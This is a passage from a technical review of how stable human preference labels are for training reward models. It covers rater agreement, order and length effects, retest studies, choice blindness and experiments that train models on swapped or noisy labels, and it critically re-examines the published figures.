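| Two raters, preferences worked out from ratings | 54% | 14% |
| One rater, comparing and then rating or the reverse | 60% | 12% |

In the remaining cases, only one of the two judgements was a tie. Chance-corrected agreement between raters was nearly the same for comparisons (weighted kappa 0.40) and ratings (0.38), so the study does not support the common view that comparisons are more reliable. Students agreed with their own earlier judgement in the other format only about as often as two different students agreed when both made comparisons.

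Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that disagreement depends more on how the question is asked than on the items themselves. They called an item ambiguous if the two students' scores were at least 3 points apart, which happened in about 10% of ratings and 13% of comparisons. The overlap between the two sets of ambiguous items was only 25%, so they found very few "universally ambiguous" items.

This conclusion goes further than the data allow, because two raters per item give a very noisy measure of ambiguity. Suppose 40% of items are contentious, and a pair of raters strongly disagrees on such an item a quarter of the time, whatever the format. Then 10% of items look ambiguous in each round, and 2.5% look ambiguous in both. The overlap is 25%, as in the study, even though the format has no effect. Repeating a round in the same format would have separated the effect of format from this noise. The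 60% figure for single raters needs the same comparison, since participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* changed about a third of their choices within three days with no change of format.

A comparison also depends on what the other response is. In 2024, Bansal and colleagues collected new labels for summaries and chat responses, and also asked people to compare responses to two *different* prompts. Raters agreed 68% of the time, about as often as when both responses answered the same prompt (69.5%). They could also pick a winner between two responses that had each lost to a rival on its own prompt. In one example, raters thought that one of the losing responses answered its question better than the other, a difference that ordinary comparisons don't record because both responses are labelled "rejected".

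### The same words, read or heard

Broukhim and colleagues changed the medium but kept the question and the scale the same. Their 94 participants rated responses to 100 prompts and were randomly assigned either to read the responses or to hear a speech synthesiser read them aloud. Participants received the two responses to a prompt one after the other, rated each out of 100, and then chose one or declared a tie.

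Readers and listeners gave the higher average rating to the same response on 53 of the 100 prompts, about what chance would give. Yet each group's average ratings were fairly reliable, at 0.74 for readers and 0.81 for listeners.

These figures would predict much more agreement if the medium made no difference. The correlation between the two groups' averages should then be about √(0.74 × 0.81), or 0.77. If the gaps between the two responses follow a normal distribution and have the same correlation ρ, the groups pick the same winner with probability

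$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin \rho}{\pi} \approx 78\%$$

The right benchmark is probably lower, because some of the reliability comes from differences between prompts, which don't help anyone choose between two responses to one prompt. The best benchmark would be how often two separate groups of readers pick the same winner.

Readers and listeners may have applied different standards. If every reader preferred the more detailed response and every listener the shorter one, each group would be perfectly reliable but would never agree with the other. Participants' written explanations suggest a milder version of this, with readers more often using words such as "detail" and listeners words such as "user" and "help".

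Averaged over all prompts, the medium had no significant effect on the gap between the two responses, but its effect varied across prompts with a standard deviation of about 13 points. The winner changed between text and audio on 68% of the prompts that made sense only with the preceding turn of the conversation, compared with 35% of the others. Both groups read that earlier conversation as text, so listeners had to connect what they heard with what they had read.

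Researchers could not have found any of this in a dataset collected from readers alone, because all the raters would have worked in the same medium and any effect it had on their choices would have looked like shared taste. Likewise, when every rater in a dataset answers the same question or uses the same scale, any effect of that question or scale looks like shared taste.

Listeners also needed a smaller difference to pick a winner. When readers chose one response over the other, their ratings for the two differed by 42 points on average (median 34). For listeners, the average was 28 (median 20). Developers who turn ratings into choices will discard more than half of the listeners' choices if they treat any gap below 25 points as a tie, a threshold that works for readers.

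Part of the gap between listeners and readers came from the flat synthetic voice. In a follow-up with 30 of the prompts, a more expressive voice closed about 61% of the gap, after adjusting for how widely each person used the scale. In another follow-up, using separate voices for the user and the assistant in the earlier conversation closed about 68%. The gap remained with other flat voices, so Broukhim and colleagues think that both the voice and the medium contribute. The follow-ups had only 15 to 23 listeners per condition, and one voice differed from the original in speed and speaker as well as expression.

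### Order and length

Participants in the speech study rated whichever response came second about 3 points higher, and the effect was similar for readers and listeners. The researchers varied which response came first, so the effect did not systematically favour either one.

Most raters see two responses side by side, where the effect of position may be smaller. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) reports that in conversation data with randomised positions, people chose the second response almost exactly 50% of the time, while one Claude model chose it more than 60% of the time. The even split among people rules out a general bias towards one position, but some raters could still favour the first response and others the second.

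In Dsouza and Kovatchev's data, students chose the response listed first 43% of the time and the other 37%. The responses listed first also received slightly higher ratings when students saw them alone, so Dsouza and Kovatchev reasonably conclude that students chose them more often because they were better, rather than because of their position.

Agreement rates are a poor way to detect order effects. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) gave the two orders of each pair to different people, so that nobody could repeat a remembered answer, and found a lot of inconsistency. But different people disagree even when they see the same order. Let *q*₁ be the share of raters who choose response A when it comes first and *q*₂ the share who choose it when it comes second. Then

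$$\text{agreement within an order} - \text{agreement across orders} = (q_1 - q_2)^2$$

Raters might choose response A 60% of the time when it comes first and 80% of the time when it comes second. Two raters who see the same order would then agree 60% of the time on average, and two who see opposite orders would agree 56% of the time. Order changes the share of raters choosing A by 20 percentage points but changes agreement by only 4, so comparing the shares for each order shows the effect more directly.

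Counterbalancing works well in this example. When the two orders are pooled, raters choose A 70% of the time, compared with about 71% if order had no effect and raters followed the Bradley–Terry model. Individual labels on close pairs still depend partly on the order, but a reward model trained on many of them should learn nearly the right gap.

Length can't be handled in this way, because it is a property of the response. In the speech study, responses one standard deviation longer got about 4.9 more points from readers and 3.5 more from listeners, a difference between the groups that was only just significant (p = 0.045). *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) found a similar association, of 5.6 points, after controlling for the prompt, the AI model and the position. This was larger than the associations for lists and headings (1.9) and relevance to the prompt (3.7). However, adding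 length and four other features that its survey had not asked about raised the share of variation in ratings that the analysis explained only from 19.5% to 23.1%.

In the 2023 study of Alpaca's responses, by contrast, the preferred and rejected responses both averaged 49.5 words. All the responses came from one model with a low length limit, so raters had less difference in length to notice. Broukhim and colleagues chose a quarter of their prompts from those whose responses differed most in length.

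None of these studies edited a response to change only its length. Longer responses may get higher ratings because raters mistake length for effort, or because they contain more of what the asker needs. If raters are mistaking length for effort, shuffling and adding raters will not remove the preference from the data, and the reward model will learn to reward length itself.

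## Repeated judgements by the same rater

Most of the experiments on labels, scales and media had no control group that judged the same responses twice with nothing changed. A few other studies have collected such repeated judgements, which show how often raters change their answers when the description stays the same.

### The same pairs, three days later

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* has the most direct test of whether raters repeat their judgements. Its participants compared pairs of answers to questions they had once asked ChatGPT. In each pair, one answer was written with access to a profile of the participant and the other without. Ten participants returned three days later and judged 75 of their pairs again, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response as before in 51 of the 75 pairs.

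| First choice | Same response preferred again | Rate (95% interval) | Implied chance of picking the favoured response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Much better" | 34 of 46 | 74% (60% to 84%) | 85% |
| "Slightly better" | 17 of 29 | 59% (41% to 74%) | 71% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68% (57% to 77%) | 80% |

The last column assumes that every change was noise and that all the pairs in a row were equally hard. For example, someone who picks the favoured response 80% of the time repeats a choice 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). The intervals treat the 75 judgements as independent, but only ten people made them, so the true uncertainty is larger. The gap between strong and slight preferences could be chance, though it is in the expected direction.

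The 68% may also understate the participants' stability. None of the 75 first choices was a tie, so the researchers must have left ties out of the retest. Participants could still call the answers "about the same" on the retest, and the study counts that as a change. The paper does not give the number of changes that were moves to a tie, but participants called a tie in 18% of judgements overall. If they did so equally often on the retest, 13 or 14 of the 24 changes were moves to a tie and only 10 or 11 were reversals. Participants would then have repeated their choice on about 83% of the pairs where they had a preference both times, and the 80% in the table would become 91%.

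The selection of pairs probably made it easier for participants to repeat their choices. For each participant, an AI model had picked the 15 pairs out of 100 in which the profile made the most difference, so ordinary pairs may be harder to judge consistently. The participants had also asked the questions themselves, so they did not have to guess who was asking. But their circumstances could change. One question was about finding time to work on a presentation due the next day, and a different answer might well seem better three days later.

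The paper compares its reward model's accuracy on strong preferences (72.8%) with the 73.9% retest rate, and describes the model as approaching human consistency. But the retest rate, like agreement between raters, is not a ceiling on accuracy, because it compares two noisy choices and the model has to match only one. If the changes between test and retest were noise, a model that always predicted the response a participant leaned towards would match about 85% of the strong choices.

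In theory, the retest rate exceeds agreement between raters only to the extent that raters have lasting differences. Estimating those differences requires both rates from the same pairs, but here each pair drew on one person's history and nobody else judged it. The retest rate of 68% therefore doesn't establish that nearly all disagreement is noise, even though different raters agree on a similar share of comparisons of chat responses, roughly 63% to 70%.

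### Repeats within one sitting

Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, measured both rates on the same kind of item, but asked how similar two AI responses were, not which was better. Eight annotators used a five-point scale. Each rated three pairs a second time, at least 12 items later and with the two responses in the opposite order.

| Question | Same rating on repeat | Within one point on repeat | Two different raters within one point |
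| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overall similarity | 16 of 24 | 24 of 24 | 78% |
| Similarity of meaning | 19 of 24 | 24 of 24 | 82% |
| Similarity of form | 18 of 24 | 24 of 24 | 84% |

These annotators agreed with themselves more than with each other. If the true chance of a repeat rating falling within one point of the first were 84%, all 24 would do so less than 2% of the time. Ratings of meaning were repeated exactly most often but had the lowest chance-corrected agreement between raters (ordinal alpha 0.33, against 0.61 for form). This would be expected if each annotator had a settled but different idea of when two texts mean the same thing.

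Some of the consistency may come from raters remembering their earlier judgements, since the repeats came in the same round of about 40 items. Judging similarity is also a different task from judging quality, because a rater can be sure that two answers are alike in meaning and still waver over which one to choose.

### Four kinds of answer

A retest rate doesn't show why people change their answers. The political scientist Philip Converse found in 1964 that many people who gave an opinion on a political issue gave an almost unrelated one when asked again months later. He concluded that they had no opinion and had answered to be obliging. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that some preference data has the same flaw, and sort raters' answers into four types.

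| Type | What lies behind the answer | Main warning sign | Suggested handling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Non-attitude | No preference; the rater answers because the task requires it | Different answers to the same item at different times | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | A judgement assembled on the spot from whatever stands out | Different answers to equivalent wordings | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
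| Measurement artifact | A misread task, a misused scale or inattention | Answers that depend on order or contradict the content | Fix the task or screen the raters |
| Genuine preference | The rater's own values or tastes | None: it survives the tests and fits related judgements | Train on it |

They also propose checking whether a rater takes consistent positions on different items that involve the same value.

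The tests separate the types less neatly than the table suggests. Someone with no preference will also answer equivalent wordings differently, and someone who forms a judgement on the spot may form a different one next week. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that the two can look identical in the data, and they tell them apart by the content being rated. If a person gives very different scores to a reply to "Hello", they call it a non-attitude, since they can't think of a preference that would explain the difference. If the reply is about whether Kanye West is a good role model, they call it a constructed preference, because the rater may have found the reply balanced on one occasion and evasive on another.

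They suggest that a rater who repeats only about half of their choices between two responses is probably reporting non-attitudes. But a careful rater given closely matched pairs would also repeat only about half.

### Did PRISM's raters contradict themselves?

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for contradictions in two existing datasets, both of which contain scores for single items rather than comparisons. In one of them, PRISM, 1,500 people in 75 countries talked to AI models and scored the responses. Using text embeddings, which represent the meaning of a text as a list of numbers, Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 cases in which one person had scored two near-identical items. In 136 of these (20%), the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100.

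Many of these judgements were probably made at the same moment, although the paper describes them as made on separate occasions. According to *PRISM-X* (2026), PRISM participants continued each conversation with the model they had rated highest, and at every later turn they scored two responses from it, generated with some randomness. When the model produced the same reply twice, the participant scored two identical texts.

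Of the 136 pairs, 135 had identical prompts, 65 also had identical responses, and 44 of those came from the same model. Some of the published examples are messages that people are unlikely to type word for word in two conversations, such as "You can clearly see he is confused and befuddled." A rater who scores two copies of the same reply differently adds noise to the data, but they may have assumed that the two replies must differ somehow. Such scores are weak evidence of whether the rater would change their mind a week later.

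Greetings are the messages most likely to be real repeats. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) notes that when one person sent several similar opening messages, these were mostly greetings. One participant scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100, and Ghafouri and colleagues argue that no preference could produce that range. But participants scored several models' replies to their opening message, so the same plain reply might get 100 next to poor replies and 10 next to livelier ones. The scores would then be inconsistent as absolute ratings but would still rank each set of replies sensibly.

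Ghafouri and colleagues classified the 44 strictest cases as 25 non-attitudes, 14 constructed preferences, 4 measurement artifacts and 1 genuine but unsettled preference. They acknowledge in an appendix that these shares don't describe PRISM as a whole, since a pair had to conflict by at least 15 points to be included, which excluded stable preferences. They also present the link between content and type as support for the scheme, because all 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings, were classified as non-attitudes. But the coders had used the content to decide whether a preference was plausible, so the link largely results from how they classified the cases.

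The paper also reports, more misleadingly, that the typical PRISM participant gave conflicting scores to 56% of the similar pairs they had judged. This is hard to reconcile with the 20% conflict rate among the 683 pairs. It is close to the rate in a much larger pool described in an appendix, where 55% of 43,933 pairs with similar prompts differ by 15 points or more. Since participants scored several responses to each message, most of that pool probably consists of rival responses to the same message, which participants were supposed to score differently.

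### The same request in other words

The second dataset is *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people each rated how harmful 150 prompts were, from 0 to 100. Nobody rated a prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues again used embeddings to find pairs of similar prompts. They found seven pairs and judged three of them equivalent. Across these three, 16.7% of raters gave the two prompts scores more than 30 points apart.

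| What both prompts are about | Average harm ratings | Raters more than 30 points apart |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Reverse-engineering an app to find its weaknesses | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |

Ghafouri and colleagues attribute these differences to wording, but they had no control group that rated the same wording twice. In the first two pairs the averages barely differ because raters who scored one wording higher were balanced by raters who scored the other higher, as would also happen with ordinary noise. Only in the reactor pair did raters tend to score the same wording higher, by about 15 points on average.

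It is also debatable whether the paired prompts are equivalent. One of the app prompts asks how a security researcher would find weaknesses "without exploiting them", while the other asks for "the detailed steps". Under the criteria the researchers applied to the other four pairs, a stated safe purpose makes a prompt less harmful and a request for more information makes it more harmful, so the second prompt would rank as more harmful.

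Embeddings are a rough guide to equivalence. Qiu and colleagues found that the embedding similarity of two responses correlated at only 0.42 with people's ratings of how similar the responses were in meaning. They used a different embedding model and compared responses instead of prompts, so their result may not apply here.

The other four pairs each had one prompt that Ghafouri and colleagues considered clearly more harmful. In 7.9% of cases, a rater scored that prompt more than 15 points lower than the other. One person gave 100 to a request for a description of children tormenting a cat, and 6 to a request for a more graphic version. It's hard to see a coherent view of harm behind those scores, though the paper acknowledges that the rater may have misread the scale. These reversals are the best evidence in either dataset that some ratings carry no information, and they are fairly rare.

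Ghafouri and colleagues also surveyed 15 people on two reworded pairs, and report that about 13% of them (two people) moved by at least 15 points on either pair. They report an average shift of 17.7 points across the two pairs, with a standard deviation of 11.5, which implies an average shift of at least 26 points on one of them. If 13 of the 15 people moved by less than 15 points, the other two would have had to move almost the full length of the scale to produce that average, so one of the figures is probably wrong.

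### Removing the "inconsistent" raters

The paper claims that removing highly inconsistent raters flips the majority harm label for 18.6% of the *PluriHarms* prompts. The researchers measured inconsistency from each rater's scores on different prompts, not from repeated judgements of the same prompt. For each rater and each theme, such as child harm or privacy, they calculated how much the rater's scores varied across prompts on the theme, then divided this by the variation in random sets of the same rater's scores. They treated a ratio near 1 as a sign of weak or absent preferences.

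But Li and colleagues wrote the prompts to range from harmless to clearly harmful, so prompts on the same theme should get different scores. A rater who gives 5 to a question about how schools teach online safety and 95 to a request for help with grooming a child will have a high ratio and look inconsistent, while a rater who gives 90 to anything that mentions children will look consistent.

The second rater is also harsher, which could explain why "consistent" raters scored prompts 13 points higher on average. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret the same result as evidence that unstable raters are more permissive. One of their analyses favours the first explanation. The ratio varied much more across themes than across raters (variances of 0.036 and 0.008), as it would if it depended mainly on the range of prompts in each theme. Raters' age, education, politics and other traits barely predicted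 it.

The 18.6% seems to be a miscount. In the simulations, panels of five raters drawn only from the more consistent half gave a different majority label from panels drawn from everyone on 17 of the 150 prompts, or 11%. Panels drawn only from the less consistent half did so on 11 prompts. The two counts add up to 28, or 18.7% of the prompts, so the published figure appears to include labels that flipped when the researchers removed the consistent raters.

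Even 11% is probably higher than it would be for other sets of prompts, because Li and colleagues aimed for 64% of their prompts to fall near the middle of the harm scale, where a small change in the average can flip a label.

### Objections and replies

One objection to the whole argument is that better noise models could handle unstable answers, for example by giving each rater their own reliability in the Bradley–Terry model. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that the four types need different remedies. They say a developer should drop an answer with no preference behind it but ask a better question when the answer depends on wording, and that a single noise parameter does not show which remedy is needed. This is a good point, but it requires tests that can distinguish the types, and so far a researcher has mostly done this by reading the content. Their second reply, that inconsistency pushes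 ratings in one direction, depends on the doubtful ratio.

A simpler explanation for the contradictions is that raters weren't paying attention. Ghafouri and colleagues reject this because contradictions persist among people who pass attention checks and vary with the type of content. They give no figures for the first claim. The variation by content doesn't rule out inattention, because people presumably pay less attention to greetings than to moral questions.

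They answer the complaint that such checks cost too much with a budget. Five raters who each judge 2,000 items at $0.50 an item cost $5,000, and repeating 5% of the items adds $250. They recommend putting at least 20 other items between a judgement and its repeat, and preferably doing the repeat in a different session. They consider 15 to 20 repeats per rater enough to estimate that person's consistency reliably, which is optimistic. If a rater makes the same choice on 14 of 20 repeats, the 95% interval runs from 48% to 85%, so the rater could be choosing at random or be very consistent. The 100 repeats per rater in their budget would narrow the interval to about 60% to 78%.

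They concede that nobody knows how common these problems are in companies' training data, or whether they noticeably affect the resulting models.

### Raters who defend a response they rejected

Researchers can also test how firmly raters hold a choice by secretly changing it. In 2005, Petter Johansson and colleagues asked people to choose between two faces, sometimes swapped the chosen face for the other one, and asked for an explanation. People noticed only 13% of the swaps and otherwise gave reasons for a choice they had not made, an effect called choice blindness.

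Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, repeated the test with AI responses. Each of 50 participants compared 20 pairs of short responses from Anthropic's data. After ten of the choices, the participant saw a new page with a single response under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and was asked to justify the choice. On four of these ten pages, the response was the one the participant had rejected.

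Participants did not object to 182 of the 200 swaps (91%, with an interval of 86% to 94%), and 39 of the 50 did not object to any of their four. One participant compared two answers to the question of why Lucifer is called the morning star and chose the one that explained the link with the planet Venus. The page then showed the other response instead, which calls Lucifer a planet and the brightest object in the night sky after the moon and the sun. The participant praised it for "specific and accurate information".

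The 91% overstates how many swaps went unnoticed. Two AI models coded the written justifications, and counted a swap as detected only if the participant said that the response shown was not the one they had chosen. Criticising the response did not count. About 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps, including nine who never objected during the task but described the swaps in a questionnaire afterwards. Some justifications also fitted the original choice better than the response shown. Paid workers who are asked for a justification may supply one even if something seems wrong.

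Wu argues that this distinction makes no difference to training, because a rater who notices and stays silent leaves the same corrupted label as one who doesn't notice. That would be true if annotation platforms swapped people's choices. Normally, the platform records the choice when the rater clicks, before any request for reasons, so the label is still the one the rater gave. (Wu also trained reward models on deliberately swapped labels, but the human experiment gives no estimate of how many real labels are wrong.)

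The experiment is good evidence that raters don't remember well what they chose or why. It doesn't show that the first choice was arbitrary, since nobody judged a pair twice. A rater can have a sound reason to prefer one paragraph, forget its wording within seconds, and then find something to like in the other.

The human participants' preferences on these pairs may well have been weak, because their choices matched the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time. If the participants and the original raters were equally noisy and favoured the same responses, each would have picked the favoured one about 67% of the time. People may also notice swaps more often when one response is clearly better, but Wu does not report how often the human participants noticed swaps at different strengths of preference.

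Choice blindness casts more doubt on raters' explanations than on their choices. Several studies, including *HelpSteer2-Preference* and the one by Malaviya and colleagues, sorted raters' written reasons to learn what drives their preferences. In Wu's experiment, the justifications for swapped responses were about as long as the others and took about as long to write. So a fluent explanation is weak evidence that the reasons it gives led to the choice.

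Explaining a choice may also change later ones. Wu cites a follow-up to the face experiments in which people's later choices shifted towards the faces they had been told they preferred. Raters who have to justify each judgement might therefore repeat more of them on a retest, because justifying their answers has convinced them.

### Fatigue and earlier exposure

A rater's choice can also depend on the state they are in. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that people who spend long periods on distressing material, such as conversations about abuse or suicide, come to prefer responses that offer immediate comfort and validation over those that move on to advice. They have no direct evidence from people who compare AI responses. They base the proposal on reports of psychological strain among content moderators and safety labellers, who sometimes work for the same contractors.

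Such an effect would remain after averaging, unlike random wavering. Suppose strained raters make 20% of the judgements and are 15 points more likely to choose the comforting response. The pooled share of choices for that response then rises by 3 points (0.2 × 15), for example from 50% to 53%, however many labels the developer collects. In a Bradley–Terry model this adds about 0.12 to the score gap. The change is small for one pair, but training could reinforce it if it recurs across a class of prompts. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk chose these numbers for illustration, and nobody has measured the real ones.

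A retest rate alone could easily fail to show that strain shifts a rater's preferences. If a rater chooses the comforting response 60% of the time when fresh and 75% when strained, two fresh judgements of the same pair would match 52% of the time. A fresh judgement and a strained one would match 55% of the time (0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.25), so the rater would look slightly more consistent across states than when fresh throughout. The direction of the changes is more informative. From fresh to strained, the rater would switch towards the comforting response 30% of the time and away from it 15% of the time, whereas pure noise would produce equal numbers of each.

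Preference datasets seldom contain the data needed to find such a pattern. Researchers would need to know who made each judgement and when, what the rater had read beforehand, how long they had been working and whether they had taken breaks. They would also need to know when the instructions or AI models changed, since either change could shift choices on its own. According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, the available datasets usually contain the prompt, the responses and the label, often with a timestamp, but reliable rater identifiers are less common and records of earlier exposure are usually missing. Contractors or AI companies may hold such records, but public sources don't show how often the same people do both safety labelling and preference work.

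Where identifiers and timestamps exist, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest estimating exposure from the share of sensitive prompts among a rater's recent items, and session length from the gaps between judgements. Any drift could still have several causes, because raters get faster and more practised during a session and later prompts may differ from earlier ones.

The proposed pilot study does not need raters' records because it measures how comforting the outputs of three public AI models are. It could show whether its measures of comforting language work, but it could not link that language to tired or distressed people. GPT-4o rated the new comparisons used in those models' preference training.

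An experiment with people would be more conclusive. Researchers could give each rater the same pairs early and late in a session, and randomly assign raters to read either distressing or neutral conversations in between. The neutral group would show how much choices change through practice and tiredness alone. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest similar controlled studies of neutral and stressful conditions, and warn that they would need ethical review because the material could retraumatise some participants.

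## Training experiments on unstable labels

Researchers usually estimate the effect of unstable labels by deliberately corrupting a dataset, training a reward model on it, and measuring how much worse the model performs.

### Labels swapped at random

Wu swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels on a random 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of Anthropic's 160,800 training pairs. Wu then trained Bradley–Terry reward models of two sizes, with 86 million and about 2 billion parameters, and tested them on 8,552 other pairs with their original labels.

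Swapping 16.3% of labels for the small model and 32.6% for the larger one halved what Wu calls the margin, the average gap between the scores of the chosen and rejected responses. Accuracy, the share of test pairs on which the model scores the chosen response higher, supposedly stayed "virtually unchanged".

The published figures only partly support that claim. Wu reports the drops in the small model's accuracy but shows its baseline with clean labels only in a plot. That baseline must be about 67%, because accuracy fell by 17.4 points to roughly chance (50%) when half the labels were swapped.

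| Labels swapped | Fall in accuracy | Implied accuracy | Lead over chance lost | Labels needed for the same precision, in theory |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | – | 67% | – | 1× |
| 10% | 0.9 points | 66–67% | 5% | 1.6× |
| 20% | 2.5 points | 65% | 14% | 2.8× |
| 30% | 4.5 points | 63% | 26% | 6.3× |
| 50% | 17.4 points | 50% | All | No number is enough |

Accuracy does not reveal the damage at 10%, but at 30% the model has lost a quarter of its advantage over random guessing, which a developer with a clean model for comparison would notice.

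The halved margin also sounds worse than it is. If raters choose a response with probability *p* and a share *s* of labels is swapped at random, the dataset records the choice with probability

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + (1-2s)\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

With 16.3% of labels swapped, a 90% preference becomes a 77% preference, and the best-fitting score gap falls from 2.2 to 1.2. The order of the responses stays the same, and developers can compensate for smaller gaps by weakening the penalty for drifting from the starting model. They still need more labels, because when a fraction *s* of labels is swapped, each label on a close pair gives only (1 − 2*s*)² as much information about the gap. The last column of the table uses this formula.

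In a simulation, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) drew 300,000 labels from the Bradley–Terry model, and 33.6% of them differed from the labels a noiseless rater would have given. Performance followed the same trend as with noiseless labels, but less closely. The paper attributes the looser fit to needing more comparisons for the noise to average out.

Errors in the test labels are a better reason to think that accuracy hides damage. Wu infers from the 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers that 10% to 15% of the original labels were already noise. But if both groups favoured the same response and were equally inconsistent, 63% agreement means that each picked the less favoured response about 25% of the time. With a quarter of the test labels wrong, measured accuracy falls by only half as much as true accuracy, so the measured falls of 0.9, 2.5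 and 4.5 points would correspond to true falls of about 2, 5 and 9 points.

Wu also found that a model trained with 10% of labels swapped favoured a different response from the clean model on 11% of test pairs. Accuracy fell by only 0.9 points because about 6% of pairs went from right to wrong and 5% went the other way. Two clean models trained from different random starting points would also disagree on some pairs, but Wu doesn't report how many.

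To test whether this affects what users receive, Wu ran a best-of-N test, generating 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, selecting the one each reward model scored highest, and scoring the selected responses with the clean model. The clean model's picks improved the average score by 0.335, and the gain shrank as more labels were swapped and disappeared at 50%. Because the clean model also scored its own picks, the test measures agreement with that model more than quality. Even the worst models gave their picks higher scores as the number of candidates grew, which Wu calls an illusion of improvement, but the highest of 64 scores will usually exceed the highest of two even if the scores are random.

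Percentages of "corrupted" labels are not comparable across studies, because some studies swap labels and others randomise them. A random label is right about half the time, so randomising 50% of labels does roughly as much damage as swapping 25%. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) randomised labels in HelpSteer2. Accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test with mostly clear-cut pairs, was 84.3% with clean labels, 80.4% with a quarter randomised, 75.7% with half, and 53.2% with all.

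### Errors with a pattern

Errors that follow a pattern do more harm than random ones because collecting more labels repeats them. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) compared the two using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the assistant on comparisons without a separate reward model. Flipping 10% of labels at random lowered accuracy from 63.3% to 62.3%. Flipping the same share based on response length lowered it to 51.7%, close to chance. Results at higher flip rates fluctuate by a few points, so the exact numbers are unreliable, but the 10.6-point gap between the two conditions at 10% is much larger than those fluctuations.

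Wu's models also relied more on length as labels got worse. The correlation between score and length rose from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.29 with 30% swapped. (Wu's headline comparison, from 0.16 to 0.39, uses a different correlation measure for each figure.)

Wu also tested which label errors do the most harm by swapping 30% of labels, either on the pairs with the largest margins or on those with the smallest. The small model favoured a different response from the clean model on 40% of test pairs when close pairs were swapped, 23% when clear pairs were swapped, and 20% when the same share of pairs was swapped at random. Since raters are least consistent on close pairs, Wu concludes that real instability does more harm than random noise.

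Wu's result is puzzling because the Bradley–Terry model predicts more harm from swapping clear pairs. Reversing the labels on a pair that raters split 55 to 45 changes the preference rate in the labels by 10 points, whereas reversing a 95 to 5 pair changes it by 90. Wu offers no mechanism for the opposite effect. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) found that flipped labels reduced accuracy faster on the dataset whose chosen and rejected responses differed more, which fits the prediction. Wu's test is also harsher than real instability because it reverses all the close pairs, while a wavering rater reverses about half.

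### Training on pairs with high or low agreement

Other researchers keep the labels unchanged and choose pairs by how much raters agreed on them. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023), an early example from Google, used OpenAI's comparisons of Reddit summaries, some of which many people had judged. Raters split 11 to 11 on one pair and voted 22 to 0 on another.

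They built four training sets of 2,000 pairs each: the pairs with the highest agreement, those with the lowest, a balanced mix, and a random sample. They trained a reward model on each set and compared its scores with experts' ratings of news summaries. The table gives the rank correlations for the best version of each model.

| Training pairs | Coherence | Factual consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
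| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Balanced mix | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Random sample | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

The model trained on the balanced mix was also the most accurate on held-out comparisons, and a small summariser trained with it produced the best summaries. Gooding and Mansoor conclude that reward models learn superficial features from pairs with high agreement and need harder pairs to learn subtler ones.

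The table is weak evidence for this. Gooding and Mansoor say that the balanced and random sets had similar distributions of agreement, yet the sets' correlations with factual consistency were 0.35 and 0.69. If two similar datasets can give such different results, the gaps between the others may also be due to chance. The poor result for the lowest-agreement pairs is more convincing, and we would expect it, because the "winner" of an 11 to 11 vote is arbitrary.

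Later papers mostly agree that close pairs are poor training data on their own but disagree about removing them. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter-If You Train Them Right* (2026) trained models on 5,000 pairs at a time and got better results from pairs with larger score gaps, but it recommends keeping the close pairs and training on the clear ones first. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025), performance fell sharply when the researchers discarded the 90% of pairs with the smallest differences, though the loss of data may have contributed. *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025) argues for filtering based on a simulation in which reward models got worse as more pairs became nearly even. But the simulation replaced clear pairs with ambiguous ones, so it doesn't show whether deleting the ambiguous ones would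 have helped.

### Decisive scores for divided pairs

Standard reward models also have trouble recognising pairs that divide raters. *Diverging Preferences* trained one model to predict HelpSteer2's 1-to-5 helpfulness scores, using the raters' majority vote as the label. Its predicted scores for the two responses in a pair differed by an average of 1.57 on pairs where no rater opposed the majority and 1.22 on diverging pairs. The average difference was 1.34 on pairs where each response had a rater who significantly preferred it, or 85% of the difference on undisputed pairs.

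Training on every rater's label instead of the majority's didn't solve the problem, because it also lowered the model's confidence on undisputed pairs. On MultiPref, a Bradley–Terry model's average confidence in its preferred response fell from 79% to 67% on those pairs, and from 66% to 58% on pairs that most raters called a tie.

*Diverging Preferences* proposes that the reward model predict a distribution of scores for each response, so that it can represent division directly. Its main version works as follows:

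1. For each response, the model predicts a mean score and a spread, which together define a normal distribution. The spread represents how much raters differ about that response.
2. Subtracting one response's distribution from the other's gives a distribution of score differences across raters.
3. A difference within 0.5 of zero counts as a tie, one between 0.5 and 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant preference. The area of the distribution in each range is the predicted share of raters who give that label.
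4. Training adjusts the means and spreads until the predicted shares match the labels that raters gave.

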